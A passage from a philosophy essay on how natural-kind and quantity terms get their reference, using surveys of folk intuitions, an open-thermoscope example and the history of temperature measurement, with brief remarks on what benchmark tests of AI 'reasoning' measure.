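*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) later reported contrary evidence from an online experiment in which 600 people read about samples that looked like a familiar kind but differed from it in deep structure. The experiment used three sets of questions. The answers did not support the two-sense view and were consistent with the idea that only underlying essence determines whether something belongs to a kind.

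Differences in the questions probably explain some of the variation in people's answers. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, showed people a statement that fitted the causal theory, a statement that fitted the descriptive theory, or both. People who saw both split almost evenly, but most people who saw only one accepted it, whichever it was. Devitt and Porter had hoped to vindicate the causal theory, but concluded that causal history and description both help to determine what these words refer to. People would also answer this way if they tended to agree with any reasonable statement they were shown.

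Nationality and schooling may matter too. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a ten-country study by Edouard Machery and others, in which Indian and Indonesian participants were less inclined than Americans to go by structure in the water case. The study also found that participants with more schooling were more inclined to go by structure.

### What can a survey find out?

Externalists generally reply that a survey collects people's opinions about a case, and what a word refers to may not depend on those opinions. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, says that the answers are first reactions and may not even show what people think. She asks her philosophy students: "If we called birds 'pigs', would pigs fly?" About 80% say yes, but nobody would revise the theory of truth because of that result. After a short discussion, the students see that renaming birds would not make pigs able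 to fly, which they knew all along.

Martí also considers the stories too trivial to make people think. In one of Devitt and Porter's, a laboratory creates a seed that looks, tastes and nourishes like rice but has completely different genes, and a chef serves it as rice. Martí asks whether you would order it for a friend who has severe allergies but can safely eat rice. She would not, because things with different underlying structures may behave differently in situations nobody has tried yet. Some participants seem to have shared this worry, since they took the experiment's question to be about whether the chef was acting properly, and Devitt and Porter had to reword it.

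Braisby and colleagues had already answered part of this. Nobody can observe how people would talk if cats turned out to be robots, so philosophers and undergraduates alike can only offer judgements about the imagined case. Kripke himself treated intuition as very strong evidence. If the judgements of ordinary speakers count for nothing, it is hard to see why his and Putnam's should count for so much. Jylkkä (2008) goes further in his doctoral thesis, arguing that people sort things into categories when they judge what a word refers to, that their concepts determine how they sort, and that concepts therefore determine reference.

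Jylkkä's conclusion is too strong if it means that speakers' concepts settle everything, because people in 1750 could not have told H2O from XYZ by consulting their concepts, however carefully. The externalist reply is also too strong if it makes speakers irrelevant. The make-up of water does not depend on anyone's opinion, but whether "water" names things with the same make-up depends on how people use the word, or would use it once they knew the facts. A good survey can provide evidence about that.

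Devitt tried to get better evidence by having people use the words instead of asking them what the words refer to. When he and Nicolas Porot did this with proper names in 2018, the results strongly supported the causal theory. Similar methods gave mixed results for biological kinds, so it is hard to blame those mixed results on a method biased against Kripke and Putnam.

Martí's second reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that Kripke and Putnam were arguing against the claim that a word *always* refers by way of a description in the speaker's mind. To refute that claim, they needed only some words, or some uses of words, that refer in another way. Putnam said in 1975 that people might call XYZ "water" if they were using it as water, and that whether tiger-like creatures on Mars were tigers would depend on the context. So mixed results need not refute externalism.

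The experiments do make the causal theory harder to apply. If a word like "gold" or "rice" can work in either way, we have to know which way people were using it before we can conclude that an old test was wrong about a sample. Martí says the deeper point was always about the things, and that rice and the synthetic seed are different kinds whatever we call them. That is true, but someone who thinks the chef spoke truly when he called the seed "rice" can agree.

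### When the users can say what they mean

These studies covered liquids, metals, plants and animals. None tested whether people would say that an AI model reasons, or how they use any other word for a mental ability. The nearest comparison is earlier work by Knobe, Prasada and Newman on words such as "artist". People say that someone who paints only for money is an artist in one sense but ultimately not truly one. But that painter lacks a certain kind of commitment, and "reasoning" may not depend on commitment in the same way.

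Unlike Oscar in 1750, researchers who use "reasoning" as a technical term can announce that it refers to whatever process mostly explains success on certain tasks, and that they will stop applying it to any model that turns out to succeed by other means. A survey of the public could not show that they were wrong to do so, just as cooks' usage does not show that botanists are wrong to count tomatoes as fruit. The survey results are still a warning that people outside research may use the word differently. A company that buys a model to check its accounts may care only that the answers are right, and could say that anything that produces them "reasons".

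The difference between the two uses may depend on whether people have a practical interest in the thing, rather than on context. Devitt and Porter later came to this conclusion by comparing "rice" with "Rio de Janeiro Myrtle", the name of a plant that few people have any use for. The causal theory did well for the myrtle and badly for rice in both practical and scientific settings. If they are right, it may be difficult to keep "reasoning" tied to a hidden process even among specialists, because most of them also want the models to be useful.

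People also do not always use a word as they say they will. Braisby and colleagues asked their second group whether someone could consistently call both "Tibby is a cat" and "Tibby is not a cat" true, or both false. Of the 37 students, 27 said no, but the 27 contradicted themselves about as often as the rest. So it helps to look at what researchers do when a model passes a test by memory, as well as at the definition in their paper. If they still say that the model reasons, they are not using the word as they said they would.

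In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann asked people whether "water" or "salt" would change its reference after speakers had constantly applied it to a different kind of thing. The answers supported a view on which a word can come to refer to a different kind of thing once that kind becomes the source of the beliefs speakers associate with the word, even if they never decided to change its meaning.

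## How a test could name a quantity, and which one

The words in those surveys stand for things that people can point to, but nobody can point to a temperature or an electric charge, only to something hot or charged. In "Explanation and Reference" (1973), Putnam suggested that people introduce a word like "electricity" by describing certain effects and using the word for whatever physical magnitude, or quantity, is responsible for them. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, notes that Putnam considered this a customary way to name a magnitude but never said it was the only one.

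In Putnam's example, Benjamin Franklin tells a bystander that electricity behaves in some ways like a liquid, collects in clouds, and flows down to earth in a bolt of lightning. The bystander can then use the word "electricity" to refer to the same quantity as a modern physicist does, although neither he nor Franklin has a correct theory of it. Franklin's description only has to be close enough to the truth to show which quantity he means.

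Putnam later proposed giving speakers the benefit of the doubt. If a speaker's description is wrong because of mistaken beliefs, we should assume he would have accepted a reasonable correction. Niels Bohr's early description of the electron was false, but he later corrected it himself, so his word had referred to electrons all along. "Phlogiston" named a substance that burning things supposedly give off. Burning things actually take in oxygen, but Putnam thought it unreasonable to treat the old description as a mistaken description of oxygen. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, accepts both verdicts but complains that Putnam has no way of telling a reasonable correction from an unreasonable one.

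A description can also give too little information. In a story that Hao adapts from Berent Enç, a gardener called Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and decides to call whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning, his teacup is broken. If all Smith knows about Snowwhite is that it destroyed his lettuces, he has no reason to say that it did or didn't break the cup. If he had noticed teeth marks on the leaves, he would have some basis for judging. People with a new measuring instrument are often in Smith's position. They know that something produced a high reading, and they want to know whether the same thing caused another effect, such as butter softening.

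### Naming, ordering and numbering

A bucket may or may not contain water, but everything in the room has a temperature, so there is no point in asking which things have one. People want to know which of two things is hotter, and by how much. They might therefore achieve three things: refer to a quantity, order its degrees, and give it a numerical scale.

People can refer to a quantity without being able to order its degrees. Franklin could talk about electricity before anyone could say which of two clouds held more of it. To order the degrees, people must be able to say consistently which of two things has more, so that if *a* has more than *b* and *b* has more than *c*, then *a* has more than *c*. Ordering test results isn't enough, since any set of numbers can be put in order. A magazine can rank cities by adding up points for rents, rainfall and restaurants, but it doesn't follow that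 there is some quantity Vienna has more of than Leeds.

On a numerical scale, the sizes of the gaps mean something, as well as the order. Let *T* be temperature in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. Then *T*, *T*² and log *T* all put things in the same order, but only on *T* is the step from 280 to 290 kelvins as big as the step from 290 to 300. Physicists took a long time to settle which scale to use, but people who had the order right and the spacing wrong were still talking about temperature. A quantity that puts things in a different order is a more serious problem, because the word might stand for that quantity instead.

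We can write a reading as

*s* = *f*(*q*, *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ),

where *q* is the quantity that people hope to measure and the *n*'s are all the other influences on the reading. If people use the readings to introduce a word for *q*, as Putnam describes, three things must hold:

1. *q* exists.
2. Under normal conditions, *q* produces the differences in the reading. That is, with the other influences fixed, *s* always moves in the same direction as *q* rises, and the usual changes in the other influences matter much less than the usual changes in *q*.
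3. No rival quantity does this equally well.

Raatikainen's discussion of Jack the Ripper shows how a name can have nothing to refer to. Kripke thought that this name might mean the man, whoever he was, who committed all or most of certain murders. If each victim had a different killer, Jack the Ripper did not exist, although the murders were still real. Similarly, if every high reading on an instrument had a different cause, the word would have no quantity to name, although the readings would still be genuine.

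The condition about rivals causes the most trouble, even for a very simple instrument.

### An open thermoscope

A thermoscope shows changes in temperature without measuring them on an agreed scale. One kind is a glass bulb with a long, thin neck, warmed slightly and stood neck down in a dish of water. As the air in the bulb cools, it shrinks, and water rises partway up the neck. After that, the water falls when the air warms and rises when the air cools. But the dish is open, so the atmosphere also presses on the water, and changes in atmospheric pressure move the water level too.

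If we ignore the small weight of the water in the neck, the volume of the trapped air is

*V* = *Nk* × *T*/*P*,

where *N* is the number of molecules in it, *k* is a constant of nature, *T* is the temperature and *P* is the pressure of the atmosphere. Nothing gets in or out, so *N* stays the same. The reading therefore depends only on the ratio of temperature to pressure.

Suppose the owner marks temperatures on the neck on a day when the pressure is 1013 hectopascals (hPa), about average at sea level. A storm then lowers the pressure to 983 hPa while the room stays at 293 K (20 °C). The trapped air expands by a factor of 1013/983, or about 1.03. At the old pressure, the same expansion would have required a room temperature of 302 K, so the owner reads a warming of about 9 K that has not happened. The table gives this case and three others, all starting from 293 K and 1013 hPa.

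| What happens | Real change in temperature | Change in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| A hand warms the bulb | +10 K | +10 K |
| A storm lowers the pressure by 30 hPa | 0 | +9 K |
| The owner carries the instrument 100 metres uphill | 0 | +3.5 K |
| The same storm also cools the room | −9 K | about 0 |

For small changes, Δ*s*/*s* ≈ Δ*T*/*T* − Δ*P*/*P*. At room temperature, a pressure drop of about 3.5 hPa has the same effect on the reading as 1 K of warming. The pressure might change by 2 hPa on a calm afternoon, which would shift the reading by the equivalent of about 0.6 K. A hand or a fire has a much larger effect, so under those conditions temperature produces nearly all the differences in the reading. In a deep cellar where the temperature hardly changes from week to week, the same instrument would mainly show changes in pressure.

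So temperature seems to meet the second condition, provided that "normal conditions" means something like a calm afternoon upstairs. But the ratio *T*/*P* accounts for all the differences in the reading, upstairs and in the cellar, in calm weather and in storms. By the standard I set out above, the ratio is the better candidate for what the owner's word names. If the word names the ratio, the reading during the storm was correct, since the ratio had gone up by 3%.

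Someone could have reason to name *T*/*P*, even though it may look like an artificial combination. In a gas, it is proportional to the space per molecule, so it is a measure of how thin the air is. Thin air gives a wing less lift, so aircraft need a longer runway on hot days and at high airfields, and pilots calculate density altitude to allow for this. A pilot who used an open thermoscope for this purpose would have no reason to correct the reading for pressure.

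Scientists sometimes report a ratio deliberately. When J. J. Thomson studied cathode rays in 1897, he found that the mass-to-charge ratio of their "corpuscles", now called electrons, was more than a thousand times smaller than that of a hydrogen atom, and he did not assume that he had found the mass alone.

Every test has a rival candidate of this sort for what it names. Whatever *q* is, the combination *f*(*q*, *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ) always accounts for the reading, because it is the reading, described through its causes. If words introduced through tests always named these combinations, no properly conducted test could be wrong, and Bridgman would have been right in practice. A causal theory of reference therefore has to explain why the owner of the thermoscope was talking about temperature rather than *T*/*P*.

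### Which of the causes?

This is a version of the qua problem. "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny asked why someone who points at an echidna names it as an echidna, when it is also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate. There are underlying similarities at each of these levels, and "the same kind of thing as this" does not specify which one the speaker means. A measuring instrument raises the same problem as the sensation in Kripke's account of heat, since "whatever is responsible for this reading" could be any of several causes.

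Devitt and Sterelny answered that the speaker also needs a description in mind, though it can be very general, such as "animal". They admitted that this was a step back towards the theories Kripke had attacked. Raatikainen thinks it was a small step, because the leading causal theorists had never denied that descriptions could help to introduce a word. People who later pick up the word from others do not need the description.

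If you had asked the thermoscope's owner what it was for, he would have said that it showed how hot or cold things were, not how thin the air was. His answer seems to settle which quantity its readings named.

Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, objects that such descriptions use general words, which must have got their reference somehow. If those words also needed a description, the same problem would arise for the general words in that description. Reinikainen adds that children learn "dog" before "animal", the opposite of what we would expect if they needed the general word to learn the specific one.

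The objection applies to the thermoscope as well. Its owner presumably learned "hot" and "cold" through his skin. On a winter morning, a steel railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, because steel draws heat out of the hand faster. So "cold" could name how fast the hand is losing heat instead of temperature. If we explain the owner's word for what the thermoscope measures by saying that he meant how hot things were, we have to explain why "hot" named temperature and not the rate of heat loss.

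But skin and thermoscope go wrong in different ways. A fall in atmospheric pressure changes the thermoscope's reading but does not make a room feel warmer. If you let the railing and the bench reach the same temperature before touching the bulb to each, the thermoscope gives the same reading for both, even though they feel different. Temperature affects both the skin and the thermoscope, so somebody who wants a word for whatever affects both can rule out the two rivals without already having a word for temperature.

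### Several effects at once

P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher developed such a definition in 2000, which Schloeder quotes in full in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*. On their account, people who introduce a word have some samples, a list of properties the samples share, and some foils, each of which lacks at least one of those properties. The word stands for whatever has the inner constitution that is part of the total cause of every listed property in every sample and that none of the foils have.

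They refer to the total cause because any one property has many causes. A gold ring shines partly because someone polished it and partly because there is light in the room, but "gold" doesn't stand for polish or light. The causes of its shine, softness and weight all include the metal's make-up.

The definition does not quite work for a quantity like temperature, because everything has a temperature, so nothing could serve as a foil. But we can change it to use pairs of situations. In a sample pair, several effects differ together. For example, on one day the butter is hard, the snow outside stays frozen, the room feels cold and the thermoscope reads low, while on another day all four are reversed. In a foil pair, one effect differs and the others do not. For example, in a room at a steady temperature, the thermoscope reads higher on a stormy day than on a calm one, but the butter is no softer.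 The word then names the quantity whose differences help explain all the differences in the sample pairs, and which does not differ within the foil pairs.

Temperature fits this definition, but *T*/*P* does not. The ratio differs between the calm day and the stormy day, but a 3% change in pressure has almost no effect on butter. The owner could have noticed that the butter was still hard without owning a barometer or knowing that air has weight. Archimedes could have found out about the false gold in the same way.

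Reinikainen would prefer to do without a list of properties. He argues that a word for an observable kind names the property that explains the vast majority of what the speaker perceives. Being a cat explains an animal's whiskers, hunting and looks, while being a mammal explains only some of its features. So "cat" names cats rather than mammals, even if the person who introduced the word had no description in mind. He thinks highly theoretical words such as "electron" still need descriptions.

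For the thermoscope, this gives the right answer only if the owner perceives more than the reading. If he perceives only the reading, *T*/*P* explains everything he perceives, so his word should name *T*/*P*. If he also perceives the snow, the butter and the warmth of the room, temperature explains most of what he perceives. So we still need several effects, whether or not he has consciously listed them.

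Even several effects may fit more than one quantity. A pot on a fire gains both temperature and heat, and telling them apart takes a different comparison, such as between a cupful and a bathful of equally hot water. Before people made such comparisons, their examples may not have settled which of the two they meant.

Schloeder objects more generally that words for kinds have what Friedrich Waismann called open texture, which means that however carefully people define a word, a case may turn up that its meaning does not settle. For example, once doctors learned to transfer embryos, one woman could provide the egg and another could carry the child. Nothing in the earlier use of the word "mother" settles which of them is the "real" mother. Schloeder thinks that the discovery of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses, raised the same sort of question about the names of the elements.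 If so, naming a sample does not settle every later case, although the causal theory seems to imply that it does.

Temperature has similar cases. In a working fluorescent lamp, the electrons are at more than 10,000 K while the rest of the gas is only a little warmer than the room. The word an early thermoscope owner used for temperature probably did not determine which of these was *the* temperature inside the lamp. But this does not matter for the reading during the storm, because a word can be indefinite in some cases and still be definite enough for a test to be wrong about others.

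### Laws as well as effects

David Lewis had a different way of making a description more informative. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he proposed that a scientific theory that introduces new words also defines them, by describing how the things they stand for are related to each other and to things we could already talk about. For one new word, we take everything the theory says using it, replace the word with *x*, and call the result *A*(*x*). The word then stands for the one thing that makes *A*(*x*) true.

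A simple theory of how hot things are might give us this *A*(*x*):

- a fire raises *x* in the things near it;
- things left touching each other end up with the same *x*;
- snow melts when *x* rises past a certain point;
- if *x* rises and nothing else interferes, the air in the thermoscope expands.

Temperature fits all of this reasonably well, but *T*/*P* fails badly on the second point. If a diver leaves a steel cylinder of air at 200 times atmospheric pressure in a room overnight, the air inside will reach the same temperature as the air outside, but *T*/*P* will still be 200 times lower inside and will stay that way as long as the cylinder holds. So someone who believes that things in contact reach the same *x* can rule out *T*/*P* without seeing a storm.

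This shows that a law can help to pick out a quantity even if we have only a few examples of its effects. But the theory has to be true, or nearly so. Suppose the owner of the thermoscope also believed that heat was a weightless fluid, and that *x* was how tightly packed this fluid was. If we include that in *A*(*x*), nothing satisfies *A*(*x*), and his word named nothing. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis allowed for a good deal of error, holding that a description need not fit perfectly to pick something out. But then we need to know how poor a fit is too poor, which is much the same question that Putnam left open about reasonable corrections.

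Stathis Psillos requires that whatever a scientific word names cause the phenomena in the way scientists described. Hao describes a dilemma about how much the description should include. If it includes too much, later science may show that nothing fits it, but if it includes too little, it may fit several things or something scientists clearly did not mean. Psillos trusts scientists to include the right amount. Hao points out that they did not always do so with electrons, since much of what early physicists believed about them turned out to be false.

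Causal descriptivism keeps the description short in a way that does not help at all. On this view, the speaker associates a name with the description "whatever stands in relation *R* to my current use of this name", where *R* is the relation that determines reference according to the causal theory. Raatikainen, who traces the view partly to Lewis's 1984 paper, objects that the description merely restates the causal theory and so inherits all its problems. If the causal history of a word does not determine whether it names temperature or *T*/*P*, a description that refers to this history will not either. Raatikainen also warns against confusing this view with Putnam's suggestion about "electricity". Putnam's description includes sparks and lightning, which are effects we can work with.

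### Instructions that outlast a theory

Hao's own proposal is meant to give early scientists a description that is exactly true even though their theories were wrong. It has two parts. One lists the causal properties that scientists attribute to the thing they are naming. The other describes the experimental set-up in which the thing appears to have those properties, including how to build the apparatus and the conditions for using it.

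For example, early physicists believed that an electron always has a definite position, which quantum mechanics denies. But they learned about electrons using instruments like the cloud chamber, a sealed box in which charged particles leave trails of droplets. At the coarse scale of a droplet trail, an electron behaves as though it had a definite position. Although the physicists could not have said how later theories would limit their claim, they knew how to build a cloud chamber, and one built today from their instructions will still detect electrons.

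Hao treats Joseph Priestley's discovery of oxygen the same way. In 1774, Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas in which a candle burned with an unusually strong flame. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston. His explanation was wrong, but he correctly described how to make the gas and what it did in his experiments. Hao concludes that Priestley was referring to oxygen when he used the term to report those experiments.

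The owner of the thermoscope can do much the same. He can explain how to blow the bulb and set it in the dish, and add that it works best indoors within a single calm afternoon. He doesn't need to know why calm weather matters. With that restriction, he can truthfully say that a rise in the quantity he means makes the water go down. The claim would otherwise be false of temperature, because the water stays still if the room warms and the air pressure rises just enough to compensate.

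But the restriction does not exclude *T*/*P*. When the pressure is steady, temperature and *T*/*P* rise and fall together, so the thermoscope's readings fit both equally well. This is a general problem with controlled conditions, because the better people are at holding other influences constant, the harder it is to tell from the results which of several quantities they are measuring. To decide between them, the owner has to rely on the other part of Hao's description, perhaps by adding that the quantity he means also softens butter or becomes equal in things that touch. Hao requires the causal properties to pick out a single kind, and warns that without them the account would turn into operationalism.

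Hao's account is attractive partly because the description fixes what the word refers to without becoming part of its meaning. The owner of the thermoscope could therefore discover that he was wrong about what raised the reading. Robert Nola had proposed a similar description without this distinction, so he had to accept that scientists would know the description to be true before doing any further experiments, and that the owner could never discover such a mistake.

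This also helps with Bridgman's claim that different procedures define different concepts. Physicists named "beta particles" through their studies of radioactive decay and found out only later that these were electrons, so two procedures had led to two names for one thing. "Neutron", by contrast, was one name for two things. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli used it for an undetected particle that radioactive atoms give off, now called the neutrino, and in 1932, James Chadwick used it for the heavy, uncharged particle he had found. So two groups can't tell from a shared name or a difference in procedure whether they are measuring the same thing, and have to investigate.

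### What people go on to do

The proposals so far concentrate on the moment when somebody introduces a word, while Richard Boyd's account pays more attention to how people use it afterwards. He holds, roughly, that a word refers to something if that thing regulates how people use the word over time, so that what they say with it tends to become more accurate about that thing. He intended this to cover much more than gold and water. Boyd (1991) observes that philosophers of science had come to apply this general approach to almost every sort of kind except the most clearly arbitrary ones.

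Suppose the owner notices that the butter is still hard although the thermoscope reads high. He begins to distrust the thermoscope in bad weather, and eventually someone seals the tube, as later makers of thermometers did. Both changes make what people say more accurate about temperature and less accurate about *T*/*P*. Pilots would have had no reason to make either change. They would have left the tube open and worried about other things that affect the air's density, such as damp.

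This is good evidence about which quantity people had in mind, and it doesn't require anyone to have started with a true theory. But the corrections come later, and during the storm nobody had sealed anything yet. Did the owner's word already name temperature, so that his reading was wrong at the time?

In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki think the relevant future theorists determine what past speakers' words referred to. They use this to explain why Antoine Lavoisier was talking about oxygen, even though he wrongly believed it was the source of all acids.

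A story by Mark Wilson, which Iikawa and Sasaki discuss, makes it harder to rely on later use. Druids on a remote island, who speak something like old English, see an aeroplane for the first time. Because it is flying, they call it a "bird". If they had first seen it after it had crashed, they would have called it a "house". Wilson concludes that before the aeroplane arrived, it was not settled whether the druids' word "bird" applied to aeroplanes. Iikawa and Sasaki accept that this is possible, but they don't want to say the same about old uses of "gold". If somebody in the sixteenth century called a piece of platinum gold, they want his statement to have been false, not merely unsettled.

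The thermoscope case is much more like the platinum case than the aeroplane case, because the owner would not have needed an accident to push him one way or the other. He already used the glass to find out how hot things were, and he would have corrected it if he had noticed the butter. He had that disposition during the storm, which is enough to make the reading wrong, and the later changes to the instrument are evidence of it. If he had had no tendency to correct it in one direction rather than another, I think we should accept that his word did not yet name either quantity.

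### Whose interests?

All these answers depend on something the user contributes, such as a list of effects, a law or a habit of correction. Another user might have contributed something else, which fits Putnam's view that people's interests help to determine which properties are important. "Water" may mean chemically pure water in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan, impurities included, in another. Normally it matters that water is a liquid, but people also speak of water in the air.

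Putnam later went further. He came to think, as McDowell explains, that it makes no sense to ask whether two things are the same without saying the same *what*. If you replace one leg of a table, you still have the same table, but not the same collection of atoms. He proposed that two samples are the same substance if they obey the same laws of nature. Even then, different sciences can give different answers, as McDowell's example of ice and liquid water showed.

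This kind of disagreement is easy to produce with quantities. A cook and a pilot look at an open thermoscope during the storm. The cook says that it is reading 9 K too high, and the pilot says that it is working perfectly. Both are right, because the cook is talking about temperature and the pilot about how thin the air is.

Reinikainen hopes to explain reference without appealing to our interests. He holds that tiger-like animals on Mars with a different chemistry would not be tigers, even if they served a zoo's purposes equally well. He may be right about tigers, because one set of facts about ancestry and genes explains nearly everything we notice about them. He is less likely to be right about instruments, because temperature and density are both real physical quantities and the same glass instrument responds to both.

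Whether a test is wrong is still a matter of fact. People's interests help determine which quantity they are talking about, but not how much of it there is. Once the cook has decided that she cares about what softens butter, her wishes don't affect whether the reading is correct.

She could change her mind about what she was measuring. But an instrument maker who says after each failure that the instrument was really meant to measure whatever it happened to respond to can never be shown to be wrong. People can be wrong about a quantity only if they are already committed to something about it besides the reading, even if only in how they would react to hard butter on a day when the thermoscope reads high. Thermoscope owners could easily meet this condition because they had butter, snow and their own skin to compare with the reading. It is harder to meet for people who have a benchmark score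 and call what it measures "reasoning", unless they can say what else reasoning should cause.

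## The history of temperature

Temperature is the usual example of a quantity that people first measured badly, without knowing what it was, and later measured well. Physicists call early thermometers inaccurate, which assumes that the makers were trying to measure the quantity physicists measure now. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang examines how thermometers improved. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of the original experimenters' readings.

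The thermometer came before the modern use of the word "temperature," which originally meant a mixture, or the right balance of one. In 1753 the *Pennsylvania Gazette* wrote that the liquor in a thermometer had risen thirty degrees, and by the 1780s it was writing about temperatures. Before that, people mostly spoke of degrees of heat. So we have to ask whether all these people were talking about the same quantity.

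### Thermometers that disagreed

A thermometer scale needs fixed points, situations in which the reading is always supposed to be the same. In 1741 Micheli du Crest used boiling water and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. The boiling point of water was less steady than people had hoped, because it rises with atmospheric pressure. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air also affects it. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. In 1776 the Royal Society of London formed a committee on the problem. It recommended a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury and advised people to surround the whole thermometer, including the stem, with the boiling water or its steam.

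Agreeing on the fixed points did not make thermometers agree in between. A maker marked the level of the liquid at 0 and at 100 and divided the distance into equal parts, which assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Different liquids made this assumption give different answers:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
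| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water is the worst of the three because it shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to 4 °C. A water thermometer therefore gets the order of some temperatures wrong as well as the spacing.

Measuring temperature raises what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. We want to know a quantity *X*, such as temperature, but we can observe only *Y*, such as the height of a liquid. We need a law that gives *X* for each value of *Y*. To test that law, we would already need to know some values of *X*, which we can find only through laws of this kind.

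De Luc thought he had a way round this. If you mix equal amounts of water at the two fixed points, the result should be exactly halfway between them. Other proportions give other known temperatures. He published his results in 1772, using a scale on which water boils at 80. When the calculated temperature was 40, his thermometers read as follows:

| Liquid in the thermometer | Reading |
|---|---|
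| Mercury | 38.6 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 |
| Water | 19.2 |

De Luc wrote of mercury, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers!" But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy doubted this, on the basis of rival theories that treated heat as a material fluid called caloric. Dalton's theory implied that De Luc's mixtures were hotter than he had calculated, while Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

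De Luc's assumption was nearly right, since the heat needed to warm water by one degree varies by only about 1% between freezing and boiling. His measurements were probably less accurate. The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault later found that mercury and air thermometers agree well between 0 and 100 °C, so most of the 1.4-degree gap for mercury probably came from something else, perhaps heat that escaped during the mixing. Nobody could have known either of these things in 1772. De Luc was right to prefer mercury to alcohol, but he could not defend that choice against someone with a different theory of heat.

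### Regnault's test

Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, tried to rely on as little theory as possible. He asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, a property he called comparability. If two of them sit in the same bath and read differently, at least one must be wrong, and we can know this without knowing the right answer. Mercury thermometers did badly at high temperatures, because the glass expands too and different kinds of glass expand differently:

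| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one filled with much thinner air than the other. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340 °C. He concluded that he would trust only air thermometers above 100 °C.

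The test depends on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. A strict follower of Bridgman could refuse to apply it, but would then have to define a separate temperature quantity for each batch of glass used in thermometers.

Comparability is still only a minimum requirement. Open thermoscopes of one design would meet it, since a storm would shift all their readings by the same amount. Different gases also gave different readings. Regnault found that air and another gas differed by almost 3 degrees at about 320 °C. His experiments could also have failed to single out one type of thermometer. Several types might each have met the requirement but given different readings from one another, or every type might have failed it.

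Pierre-Simon Laplace had already argued for the air thermometer in 1821. He derived the result that the volume of a gas at constant pressure is a true measure of temperature, but his derivation relied on repulsion between particles of caloric, which does not exist. He therefore chose the right instrument on the basis of a false theory. This is awkward for anyone who wants to justify a thermometer by its fit with the best theory of the day, and it suggests that Regnault was right to be cautious.

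### Thomson's perfect engine

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was unhappy that the scale still depended on the behaviour of one substance. He wanted a definition that would be the same for air, mercury or anything else, and found it in the theory of heat engines. A heat engine takes in heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work, and gives out the rest to a cold body. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had described an ideal engine that wastes nothing and whose efficiency depends only on how hot the two bodies are.

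In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat such an engine takes in to the heat it gives out:

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂.

If a reversible engine takes in 400 joules from a furnace and gives out 300 joules to a room at 300 K, the furnace is at 400 K, whatever the engine contains.

In 1848, Thomson first defined temperature so that a given amount of heat would do the same work in falling by one degree anywhere on the scale. By modern theory, such a scale is the logarithm of his later one, apart from the choice of unit and zero. His later definition therefore changed the spacing of temperatures but not their order.

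Kelvin defined absolute temperature using a perfect engine, which nobody can build, so he still had to connect his definition to real instruments. He argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no room and do not attract each other, would show absolute temperature. Real gases come close to this ideal. To find out how close, he and James Joule pushed gases through a porous plug. An ideal gas would leave the plug at the same temperature it entered, so they could use the small temperature change in a real gas to calculate the error of a thermometer filled with it.

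This method looks circular because Joule and Thomson needed a thermometer to measure the change, but the circularity causes little error when the correction is small. Suppose a gas thermometer needs a correction of half a degree, and the thermometer used to work out the correction has degrees that are 1% too long. The correction will then be wrong by about 0.005 degrees. Regnault had relied on the same principle when he used a mercury thermometer inside his air apparatus to allow for the small amount of air in its narrow connecting tubes. In 1854 Joule and Thomson put melting ice at 273.7 degrees above absolute zero. The modern figure is 273.15.

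### Molecules in motion

Thomson's definition makes no mention of molecules. The link with them came from the kinetic theory of gases, which explains pressure as the effect of molecules hitting the walls of a container. If a gas has *N* molecules with an average kinetic energy of *K* each, the theory gives *PV* = (2/3)*NK*. For an ideal gas we also have *PV* = *NkT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Putting the two together,

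*K* = (3/2)*kT*.

At 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, the average translational kinetic energy is 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per atom, the same for every ideal gas. A typical helium atom moves at about 1,370 metres per second and a typical xenon atom at about 240, but the xenon atom is 33 times heavier, so their kinetic energies match.

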